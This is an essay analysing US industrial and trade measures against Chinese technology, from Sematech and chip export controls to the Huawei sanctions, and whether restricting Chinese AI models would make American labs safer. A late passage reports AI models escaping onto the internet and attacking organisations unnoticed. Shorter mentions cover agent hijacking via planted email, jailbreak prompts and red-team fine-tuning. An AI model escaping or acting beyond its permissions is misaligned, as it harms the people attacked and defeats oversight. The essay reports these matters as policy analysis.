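Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what the consortium did. It might have committed members to do more of the research that benefits everyone, which firms otherwise neglect, or it might have let them share research they would have done separately, so each could spend less. A subsidy makes sense only in the first case, because in the second firms have every reason to fund the cooperation themselves.

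"High-Tech R&D Subsidies: Estimating the Effects of Sematech" compares the research spending of members and non-members of the Sematech consortium, using 71 American chip firms between 1970 and 1993 and allowing for differences between firms and between years. Membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so membership cut their research spending that year by about $300 million, or 9% of the whole sample's research budget. This fits the explanation that members shared research and so duplicated less of it.

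The companies in SEMATECH may have learned just as much for less money. Intel believed that spending about $17 million a year had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production. But the productivity data were too erratic to show whether SEMATECH had any effect on productivity. The estimate is also uncertain because the sample included only six of the 14 members, and firms had chosen whether to join. The American industry recovered in these years, but the dollar had also fallen, and the market had moved towards microprocessors, where American firms were strong.

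A subsidy for American open-weight models could have the same weakness. If several developers shared publicly funded computers, they might cut their own spending, and the public would get few extra models. Requiring them to publish their methods would help, because the benefits would reach firms outside the group. SEMATECH at first gave its members exclusive access to its results for two years, but abandoned the rule after complaints.

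### The controls on China

Unlike the earlier measures, which tried to limit Japanese sales, the current controls limit what China can buy. A 2007 rule required licences for certain American goods only if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to all Chinese buyers.

American suppliers bore some of the cost of export controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) studied suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under the controls. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They were also more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the paper found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in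 friendly countries. The study covers many industries besides AI chips, and share prices reflect what investors expect, so the $130 billion is not a measure of lost sales.

The controls seem to have kept China short of computing power. The United States hosts an estimated 75% of the world's capacity, and Chinese developers have rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough good chips at home. Closed American labs gain from this, because rivals with less computing power are likely to trail further behind.

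China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in computers. Government testers put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Distillation and more efficient training may each explain part of this.

Chinese chip makers may be the longer-term winners. Controls on Nvidia's exports protect them from their strongest competitor, much as Napoleon's blockade protected French cotton spinners from British yarn. Several Chinese cities also pay a larger share of an AI firm's computing bill if it uses Chinese chips. But the French spinners could build the machines they needed, while Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chip-making equipment. Whether the controls create a competitor will largely depend on how quickly China can make that equipment itself.

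### Did scarcity make Chinese models efficient and open?

Critics argue that the controls pushed Chinese developers into the strategy that now worries Washington. This argument contains two claims, and the evidence for them differs.

A shortage of chips forced developers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. To compensate for the slower connection, its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage data traffic between chips.

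Other savings had less to do with the controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Reflection, which had no trouble buying American chips legally, built Beam the same way. Computing power is expensive, so American developers also have good reason to economise. The controls probably made Chinese developers more efficient in some ways, but no one has shown how much of their progress came from this.

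The second claim is that the shortage encouraged them to publish their weights. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 6,000 to train its next model. The other 4,000 can serve customers, but meeting worldwide demand would take 40,000. If the model stays closed, the developer has to turn away nine-tenths of its potential customers. If it publishes the weights, hosts with their own chips can serve those customers, and the developer gains users and influence while losing few sales. With 46,000 chips, the developer could train the model and serve everyone itself, so if it published the weights, it would lose revenue whenever a customer chose another host.

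The incentive is real, but some developers published weights without it. Zhipu and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a large model, in August 2022, two months before the controls. Meta and Mistral, neither of which was cut off from Nvidia's chips, released strong open-weight models in 2023. Companies that start behind often give a product away to attract users, whatever their chip supply.

The chip controls have probably strengthened Chinese developers' existing preference for open release. If so, American policy works against itself, because the controls make these developers more likely to publish the models that other measures try to keep out. Loosening the controls might lead some of them to close their models, but it would also help them build stronger ones.

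## What did the measures against Huawei and ZTE achieve?

Huawei and ZTE, the two largest Chinese makers of mobile network equipment, are the House committees' main example of a foreign technology that the US government acted against too late. Since 2012, US officials have warned carriers about both companies, banned purchases, cut off supplies and paid to remove equipment. These measures cover most of what officials now propose for Chinese AI developers. The supply cut-offs did severe damage, but mainly to products that need a new chip for every unit sold.

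### From advice to a chip blockade

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter that denied security concerns and asked the US government for a full investigation. The House Intelligence Committee investigated, and its *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012) found that neither Huawei nor ZTE had properly explained its ties to the Chinese state. The committee conceded that this did not prove wrongdoing, but said a classified annex added to its concerns. It wanted the companies' equipment out of government systems, but only "strongly encouraged" private carriers to find other suppliers. The big national carriers mostly avoided Huawei, while small rural ones kept buying from it.

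ZTE lost its American suppliers before Huawei did, and for a different reason. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then wrote that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

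The ZTE episode showed that a supply ban could bring down a large hardware company in weeks. It also showed that a president might trade the ban away, much as the Trump administration later held back DeepSeek's listing. The episode probably gave Huawei a year to prepare.

The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei had stockpiled parts and designed many of its own chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. The listing did not cover most goods made abroad, so TSMC could keep making the chips. In May 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to chips that Huawei had designed, if they were made with certain American technology or equipment, which nearly every advanced factory uses. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until August, when the Bureau's *Addition of Huawei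 Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the controls to any chip made with such technology or equipment and bound for Huawei.

Australia had already shut Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018. Despite years of American warnings about spying, Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July because its cyber security agency had concluded that the American chip rule would force Huawei to redesign its products around components the agency could not vouch for. Britain told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Sweden followed in October 2020 and Canada in 2022, and Germany agreed a slower withdrawal with its operators in 2024.

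### What happened to Huawei

| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | Australia's 5G ban |
| 2019 | 859 | Entity List |
| 2020 | 891 | Chip rules; sale of the Honor phone brand |
| 2021 | 637 | First full year under the chip rules |
| 2022 | 642 | Canada's ban |
| 2023 | 704 | First 5G phone with a Chinese-made advanced chip |
| 2024 | 862 | |
| 2025 | 881 | |

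The measures did most of their damage to Huawei's phone business, which shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, a cheaper brand that shipped some 70 million phones a year, but Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough chips. Huawei also lost access to Google's version of Android because of the listing, and The Standard's *Huawei posts 2.2 percent growth in annual revenue* attributes the 29% fall in total revenue in 2021 to the combined loss of chips and Android.

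Huawei's substitutes took years to appear. In August 2023 it released a phone with a main chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process was roughly a generation behind the one TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020. Huawei also wrote its own operating system, HarmonyOS. By the end of 2025 more than 36 million devices ran its two latest versions, and its store offered over 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode (2026). HarmonyOS is small compared with Android, which runs on billions of devices, but Huawei might never have built it if Google had remained a supplier. In 2025 Huawei was again the top seller of phones in China, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*, though the Chinese market as a whole shrank.

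Fortune (2025) described Huawei as thriving and as having "adapted" to the sanctions, but adapting was expensive. Huawei (2026) reported research spending of 192.3 billion yuan in 2025, or 21.8% of revenue, against about 16% in 2020. Revenue was still 1% below its 2020 peak. If it had grown by 5% a year from 2020, it would have reached about 1,137 billion yuan in 2025, so actual revenue was 23% lower than it would have been on that assumption. No one knows how fast Huawei would have grown without the sanctions, but it had been growing much faster than 5% before the chip rules.

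Network equipment tells a different story. TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* gives estimates from the research firm Dell'Oro for the first half of 2025:

| Supplier | Share of world revenue | Share outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31% | 21% |
| Nokia | 13% | 17% |
| Ericsson | 12% | 16% |
| ZTE | 10% | 4% |

Huawei's world share was about 28% in 2019, the year of the listing. In 2025 it led the market outside China, even though that market includes North America, where it now sells very little. TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share* reports that its full-year 2025 share outside North America was a record 41% (the headline wrongly calls this a global figure). IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025) reports that the research firm Omdia ranked it first for radio equipment in three of five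 world regions.

The bans kept Huawei out of the countries that imposed them but did little to shrink it elsewhere. Its network business probably suffered less than its phone business because base stations don't need Google's apps, and a stockpile of chips lasts much longer when a country needs thousands of base stations rather than millions of phones.

### Removing the equipment

Congress ordered the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from small carriers' networks in a law signed in March 2020, more than seven years after the intelligence committee's warning. By then, up to a quarter of rural American carriers were running Huawei equipment, according to a rural carriers' association estimate that BIS cited. Carriers asked to replace old systems as they wore out, which would have been cheaper but much slower.

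Under the programme, carriers list their equipment, estimate the cost of replacing it, and claim the money back from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. The FCC approved estimates totalling $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, or 38% of that. Carriers waited until December 2024 for Congress to let the FCC borrow the rest. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, 2026). The public still bore the cost, since auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury.

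Work sped up once the money arrived. Carriers had finished 13 of 126 projects to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The deadline was 8 May, but the FCC extended it for most of the unfinished projects. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), about 35% of the carriers that filed updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% were short of workers, another 15% cited the weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. The FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion by the end of May, and the final cost is still unknown.

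Delay was expensive, as the House chairmen say, but Congress caused much of it. It ordered the removal and then left the programme short of money for more than four years.

### How American engineers fell silent

Engineers from rival companies meet to agree on the technical standards that let their phones and networks work together, and in these meetings they discuss unpublished designs. After Huawei's listing, American companies did not know whether their engineers could legally speak in a meeting that Huawei attended, since even a conversation can count as an export.

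Standards organisations made different guesses about whether Huawei could still take part. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, restricted Huawei's membership but soon restored it, according to ChannelNews' *Huawei Forced To Modify Membership*. ONVIF, which sets standards for security cameras, suspended Huawei in September 2019 for as long as the sanctions lasted (Security Today, *ONVIF Suspends Huawei*, 2019). Several bodies with strong European membership let Huawei stay, but American members' lawyers were less confident that this was safe.

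Standards groups asked the Commerce Department for an explicit exemption in June 2019. RCR Wireless (2019) quotes their warning that excluding large companies could start "standards wars" between competing specifications. The department's temporary licence for dealings with Huawei at first covered work on 5G standards. In August the department removed that part because it believed the ordinary rules already allowed the work. It posted an opinion explaining those rules, then withdrew the opinion.

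The listing was counterproductive in standards bodies. Officials and industry sources told Reuters that Huawei kept its seat and gained a stronger voice while American engineers sat in silence (South China Morning Post, *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*). Some organisations also left the country, including the RISC-V Foundation, which looks after an open chip design and moved its legal home to Switzerland.

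It took three rules to repair the damage:

- **June 2020.** American companies could share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations without a licence. ANSI, which coordinates American standards work, pointed out that the change covered Huawei and no other listed company. Engineers still had to worry about who else was in the room, and standards bodies often do not record their participants' employers.
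- **September 2022.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the permission to other listed companies, but not to those subject to certain additional controls. One organisation said its legal department would still keep it out of any meeting where a listed party might appear.
- **July 2024.** BIS took standards work out of the export rules altogether, as long as the technology was low-level and the participants meant to publish the resulting standard.

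In *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, which explained the last change, the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that American companies had stopped sharing information and that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. It judged the loss of American influence a far greater security threat than the release of low-level technology.

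The lasting effect on 5G is harder to establish. Perez and Chen's *US tech firms to remain involved with Huawei on 5G standards* reports that in 2020 Chinese companies held an estimated 35% of the patents declared essential to 5G, against 13% for American companies. But most of that research came before the listing, and companies decide for themselves which patents to declare. Nextgov's *Former National Security Council Officials Flag Backlash From Commerce Blacklisting Huawei* (2020) quotes Megan Stifel, a former National Security Council official, calling the listing "a newer twist on a problem that began years ago". The silence in the meetings is well documented, but these accounts do not identify a technical decision that Huawei won because of it.

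### What a listing would do to work on AI safety

If the Commerce Department added Moonshot and DeepSeek to the Entity List, as it has Zhipu, standards work would suffer less than it did in 2019. The 2024 rule would let American engineers work with Chinese ones on a published standard for testing AI models. But that rule changed only the export regulations, so if the Treasury imposed IEEPA sanctions instead, it would have to write its own exemption for standards work.

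Reports of flaws are a bigger problem. FIRST, an international forum of security teams that respond to hacking incidents, suspended Huawei in 2019 on legal advice. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that Huawei lost access to discussions of threats and an automated system for sharing information about malware. The temporary licence then in force allowed people to tell Huawei about weaknesses in its own products, but FIRST's members exchange much more than that.

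The Linux Foundation (2019), which supports open-source software, interpreted the same regulations less strictly. Some of its projects privately warn selected companies about a security fix, typically no more than two weeks before publishing it. The foundation considered this lawful even with a listed company on the mailing list, because the information was about to become public.

BIS made its exception for reporting security flaws to Huawei permanent in August 2020. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* explains that the exception covers only flaws in items Huawei owns, possesses or controls. BIS attached it to Huawei's Entity List entries, so it does not cover a researcher who wants to report a flaw to Zhipu.

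By the Linux Foundation's reasoning, an American researcher who found a weakness in GLM-5.3 could tell Zhipu privately shortly before publishing it. But the exemptions for standards and open-source work both depend on publication, and some findings should not be published, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, or the questions used to test whether it can. The most dangerous findings are therefore the legally riskiest for an American lab to share with a listed Chinese lab.

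Outsiders can test a published model without its developer's help, but they need the developer's cooperation to test it before release, as Zhipu arranged for GLM-5.3. An American software maker could freely receive early warnings from Zhipu, but it might need a licence to send back unpublished source code that helped reproduce a flaw. Many lawyers would advise against starting such an exchange. One organisation also warned BIS that large listed companies excluded from shared work might keep the vulnerabilities they discover to themselves.

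American labs may share little safety information with Chinese ones today, particularly with companies they accuse of distilling their models, so a listing might not interrupt much. But it would make cooperation harder to start after a serious incident, when both sides would need it quickly. The Commerce Department could avoid most of this problem by including exceptions for safety tests, incident reports and unpublished flaws in any new listing from the start. The exceptions would have to match what testers and incident responders do in practice, because Huawei's did not, and FIRST suspended the company despite them.

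### Is a model like a radio on a tower?

The comparison between Huawei equipment and Chinese AI models holds best for how dependence begins. Rural carriers bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap and worked, and American start-ups choose Qwen and Kimi for the same reasons. The House Committee on Homeland Security also cites the drone maker DJI, whose products police forces, farmers and utilities had come to rely on before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

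Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that officials misread the telecom case as being about spying. No one has publicly confirmed that China used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. In her view, Huawei's power came from being the supplier that customers had to return to, and users of Chinese models depend on the next release in the same way. Ethiopia let ZTE build its national network from 2006 with $1.5 billion of Chinese credit, and recovered some bargaining power only when it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. An American company can usually add a second model supplier sooner, because it does not have to build another network.

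The comparison between telecom equipment and open-weight models is weaker once a user has the product. A base station needs security updates, spare parts and often remote support, which its maker can withdraw. Downloaded weights work offline without any of these, so their developer can't cut users off in this way.

A supply ban also works differently against a model that others can copy. Huawei needed a chip for every phone it sold, so the chip rules stopped sales almost at once. Moonshot needs chips to train models and run its own service, but an American host that takes on another K3 customer supplies the chips itself. A ban like the one on Huawei could slow Moonshot's next model and reduce its API income without reducing the number of copies in use.

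The House chairmen are right that a model is harder to find than a radio, because no inspector can confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a file. Carriers could list their Huawei equipment, and the FCC could send inspectors to check whether it had been removed. The FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for one company that refused to let its inspectors in.

Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a radio, which can require climbing a tower or waiting for snow to melt. DoorDash's hardest replacement would take up to six months, while many carriers have needed years. The $5 billion bill is therefore a poor guide to the cost of removing Chinese models from American companies, except perhaps where a model is part of certified equipment that engineers must retest after any change.

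Early action also makes the most sense for certified equipment. An electricity company that has not yet built a Chinese model into its control systems loses little by choosing another one now. If the government later orders it to remove one, the carriers' experience suggests that Congress should provide the money at the same time.

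## Would less foreign competition make domestic labs safer?

Competition can push a lab to cut testing so that it releases first, or to take more care so that it keeps its customers. Restricting Chinese models could therefore make American labs safer or more careless. Economists have found both effects in other industries, including airlines and garages that test car exhausts. American labs would also still compete with one another if Chinese models were restricted.

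### Fewer teams in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

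Suppose μ and *e* are both 1, three teams start with *s* = 0.5, and no team knows its own capability or the others'. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.5, more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. It also loses about 0.0033, because the chance of disaster rises by one percentage point in the one case in three where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so every team has a reason to cut its safety. They stop at *s* = 1/3, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is two in three.

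With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*), or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. With μ at 1, that gives:

| Teams | High enmity (*e* = 1) | Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |

A race with fewer teams is safer because each team is more likely to win, and so to suffer from its own carelessness. But adding a sixth team raises the risk much less than adding a third. Five American developers of advanced models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on safety controls in September 2026. If a Chinese developer is the sixth team, removing it lowers the risk only from 83% to 80%. Halving the enmity among all six would lower the risk to 67%, and a trade conflict seems more likely to raise enmity than to reduce it.

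A ban on American use would not remove the Chinese team from the race. Moonshot would earn less revenue but would still train models and sell access to them in the rest of the world. The risk also rises when teams know how capable they all are, from 67% to 75% with three teams and high enmity. Published weights make a Chinese developer's ability easy to measure, and American labs could still measure it under a ban.

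### More profit, or a bigger prize?

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no budgets, so the model cannot show whether protected labs would spend their extra profit on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer, because each lab in its model divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

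Gan set the model's inputs so that three racing labs put half their computing power into research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. If one rule held all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Without the rule, the risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. These figures come from assumptions, not data on real labs. If Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

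In this model, extra profit doesn't change the labs' behavior if it raises the winner's prize and the rest of each lab's value in the same proportion, because each lab then weighs the same relative gains against the same risks. Its effect depends on whether it changes the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, which Gan puts at half. In the earlier pricing example, a restriction raised the closed lab's profit by 62%. If protection raised only the winner's prize by that much, then by Gan's formula a lab would accept another month's delay only if it reduced the accumulated hazard by 0.10, up from 0.083, so the labs would race faster. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

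In Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75% to 49% if the winner took a quarter of the industry's value instead of half. Cheap Chinese models could therefore slow the American race by making leadership less profitable. Dean Ball of OpenAI complained of this effect when he called open-weight models "decelerationist", but in Gan's model slowing down lowers the risk. However, the model includes only domestic labs, and a strong Chinese developer could also become another competitor for the prize.

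Gan also finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese developers fall well short of this, since they publish weights but few of their methods, usually after leading American labs have moved on to better models. American labs keep most of their findings private.

A single protected lab would not necessarily be cautious either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that raise the risk of disaster as they advance and can stop at any time. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, they still advance at least as far as a monopolist would. If firms find out only after a long delay that a rival has stopped, or strongly suspect that it never will, they may race until disaster strikes. Import restrictions would not help American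 labs see whether a Chinese developer had slowed down, or give them more reason to trust it.

Two other studies suggest that being behind matters as much as the number of rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms release too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Their taste for risk, their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all led them to choose the unsafe kind. If real labs behave similarly, the rivals that worry an American lab most are those level with it or just ahead, and in 2026 those were mostly American.

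### Industries where customers cannot see the danger

Airline passengers care about safety but can seldom judge it, because accidents are rare. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect some airlines having better managers, who make them both safer and more profitable.

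Rose's airline study is the best evidence that protected profits might improve safety, but it applies mainly to small airlines. Rose found no clear effect among the largest carriers, perhaps because the federal aviation regulator watched them more closely or because they could borrow more easily. Anthropic and OpenAI lose money, but investors have kept funding them, so they may resemble large carriers more than struggling small ones.

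Airlines also lost protection from competition during these years. Until 1978 a federal board limited how they could compete on fares and routes. In a separate review, Rose describes the fear that safety depended on those limits. Accident risk did not rise after deregulation, but the aviation regulator's safety rules stayed in place throughout.

Later work complicates the link between profit and safety. According to BYU News, a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent performance. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to make cuts that nobody will notice that year.

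Competition has a different effect when customers want the firm to be lax. New York requires cars to have their exhaust emissions tested at licensed private garages, at a price set by the state. A garage that fails a car is less likely to see it again, and may lose years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests and found that one more rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points. Garages failed only 7% of cars, so with each additional nearby rival, about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed. New garages were the most lenient. Garages that tested only their own company's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more rivals nearby.

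The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms serve each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data from more than 15 million inspections. When a new firm entered, the chance of passing the emissions test at an existing firm rose from 90% to about 95%, so about half as many cars failed. Air pollution rose by about 20% at nearby monitoring stations.

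Most of the change came when a monopoly got its first rival, and further rivals added little. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competition. The American AI market is more like New York's garages than a Chilean town with one inspection firm. Five or more labs and many hosts already compete, so removing the Chinese models would not give any of them a monopolist's freedom to refuse customers.

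A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* found more emissions cheating where competition was fiercer. But less competition did not guarantee clean cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

Competition can improve safety, as it did in English hospitals. From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital, while the government fixed the price of each treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that deaths after heart attacks fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Propper and other colleagues had found the opposite for the 1990s, when hospitals also competed on price, though competition then also shortened waiting lists. In that period, buyers could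 easily see prices and waiting times, but not the quality of care.

### Why the results differ

Hospitals that compete for patients have a reason to become safer if patients or their doctors can judge quality. Vehicle testing stations that compete for drivers have a reason to be lenient on emissions, because drivers want to pass and other people breathe the exhaust. In Chile, extra competition also raised the pass rate for brake and other safety checks, but Barahona and colleagues found no rise in road accidents. Drivers may have learned about the faults anyway and repaired them or driven more carefully, since they would be in the car.

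AI models can harm both the companies that use them and outsiders. If an attacker can hijack a company's AI agent through a planted email, the company suffers, so competition should encourage developers to prevent hijacking once buyers can test for it. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, which suggests that Chinese developers respond to this demand too. Competition should do less to make models refuse dangerous requests, because most of the harm falls on outsiders and some paying customers, including legitimate ones, want fewer refusals, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

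*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that supplies several competing firms, which build products on its AI model. In this setup, the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each wants to win customers. The developer may spend too little, because it cannot collect the full value that its safety work creates for others. Shutting out Chinese models would not by itself fix this underspending, because a developer that can charge more for any model, safe or not, has no extra reason to make it safer.

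Loss of control over a powerful model would harm the lab, its customers and everyone else, and customers cannot check for this risk before signing a contract. Neither competition nor extra profit gives labs much reason to reduce it. A lab that does not fear bankruptcy will probably spend more on prevention only if its managers care about the risk or a regulator requires it.

### What the labs' policies allow

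Both OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that take account of what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which governs its most dangerous models. The clause says OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

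A Chinese open-weight model could trigger OpenAI's adjustment clause, since anyone can strip the model's safeguards. An American ban would not prevent this, because the clause depends on a rival releasing a model, not on where customers may use it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its four conditions for an adjustment are met. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the four, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment so far.

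The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

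The new policy kept some conditions. TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

These conditions make a lab's lead over its rivals important for safety, which is the best argument that foreign competition matters. If a Chinese developer caught up, Anthropic would no longer have to delay. But a ban on using Chinese models in the United States would slow their developers only by reducing their income. Chip controls might slow them, and so might stopping distillation. Anthropic supports both.

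Gan's model is a partial test of Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls only modestly, from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three labs to the rule. The test is partial because the labs in the model are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument assumes that it is more careful than its rivals and that the world therefore loses something if it falls behind.

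### What the labs did

The clearest case of a lab saying that Chinese competition would change its releases is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1. On 27 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. Altman's post is evidence of competitive pressure, but o3-mini's release date is not, because he had already said in December that the model would come out around the end of January.

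There is better evidence that R1 influenced what American labs released. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that American labs published their own open-weight models after R1, though it does not prove that R1 was the reason. Soon after R1's release, Altman said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about open models, and the company published its gpt-oss weights that August.

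OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than a closed model in one respect. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, because they expected others to try the same. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open-weight models already public, including Chinese ones. They found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available, and cited these results in the decision to release it.

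Chinese competition seems to have given OpenAI both a reason to publish weights, which nobody can take back, and a baseline against which the added danger looked small. That baseline would remain after an American ban, since criminals could still download the Chinese models. It could also keep rising if each lab justifies its next release by pointing to a rival's last one.

Labs may also cut testing without changing any policy. When OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was then competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as well as DeepSeek, so it is unclear from the reports how much Chinese competition contributed to the shorter reviews.

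Anthropic acted more cautiously than its new policy might suggest. Two months after dropping the pause commitment, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, even though it was competing with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers. This is a single decision, and Anthropic could still sell access to selected organisations, but it shows that competition does not always lead a lab to release its strongest model.

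Other failures had no obvious link to competition. Just Security reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed what its models were doing until days or weeks later. Customers could not have seen these risks in advance and switched suppliers, because they could not inspect the labs' test systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, found limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over time.

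### When rivals can copy a model

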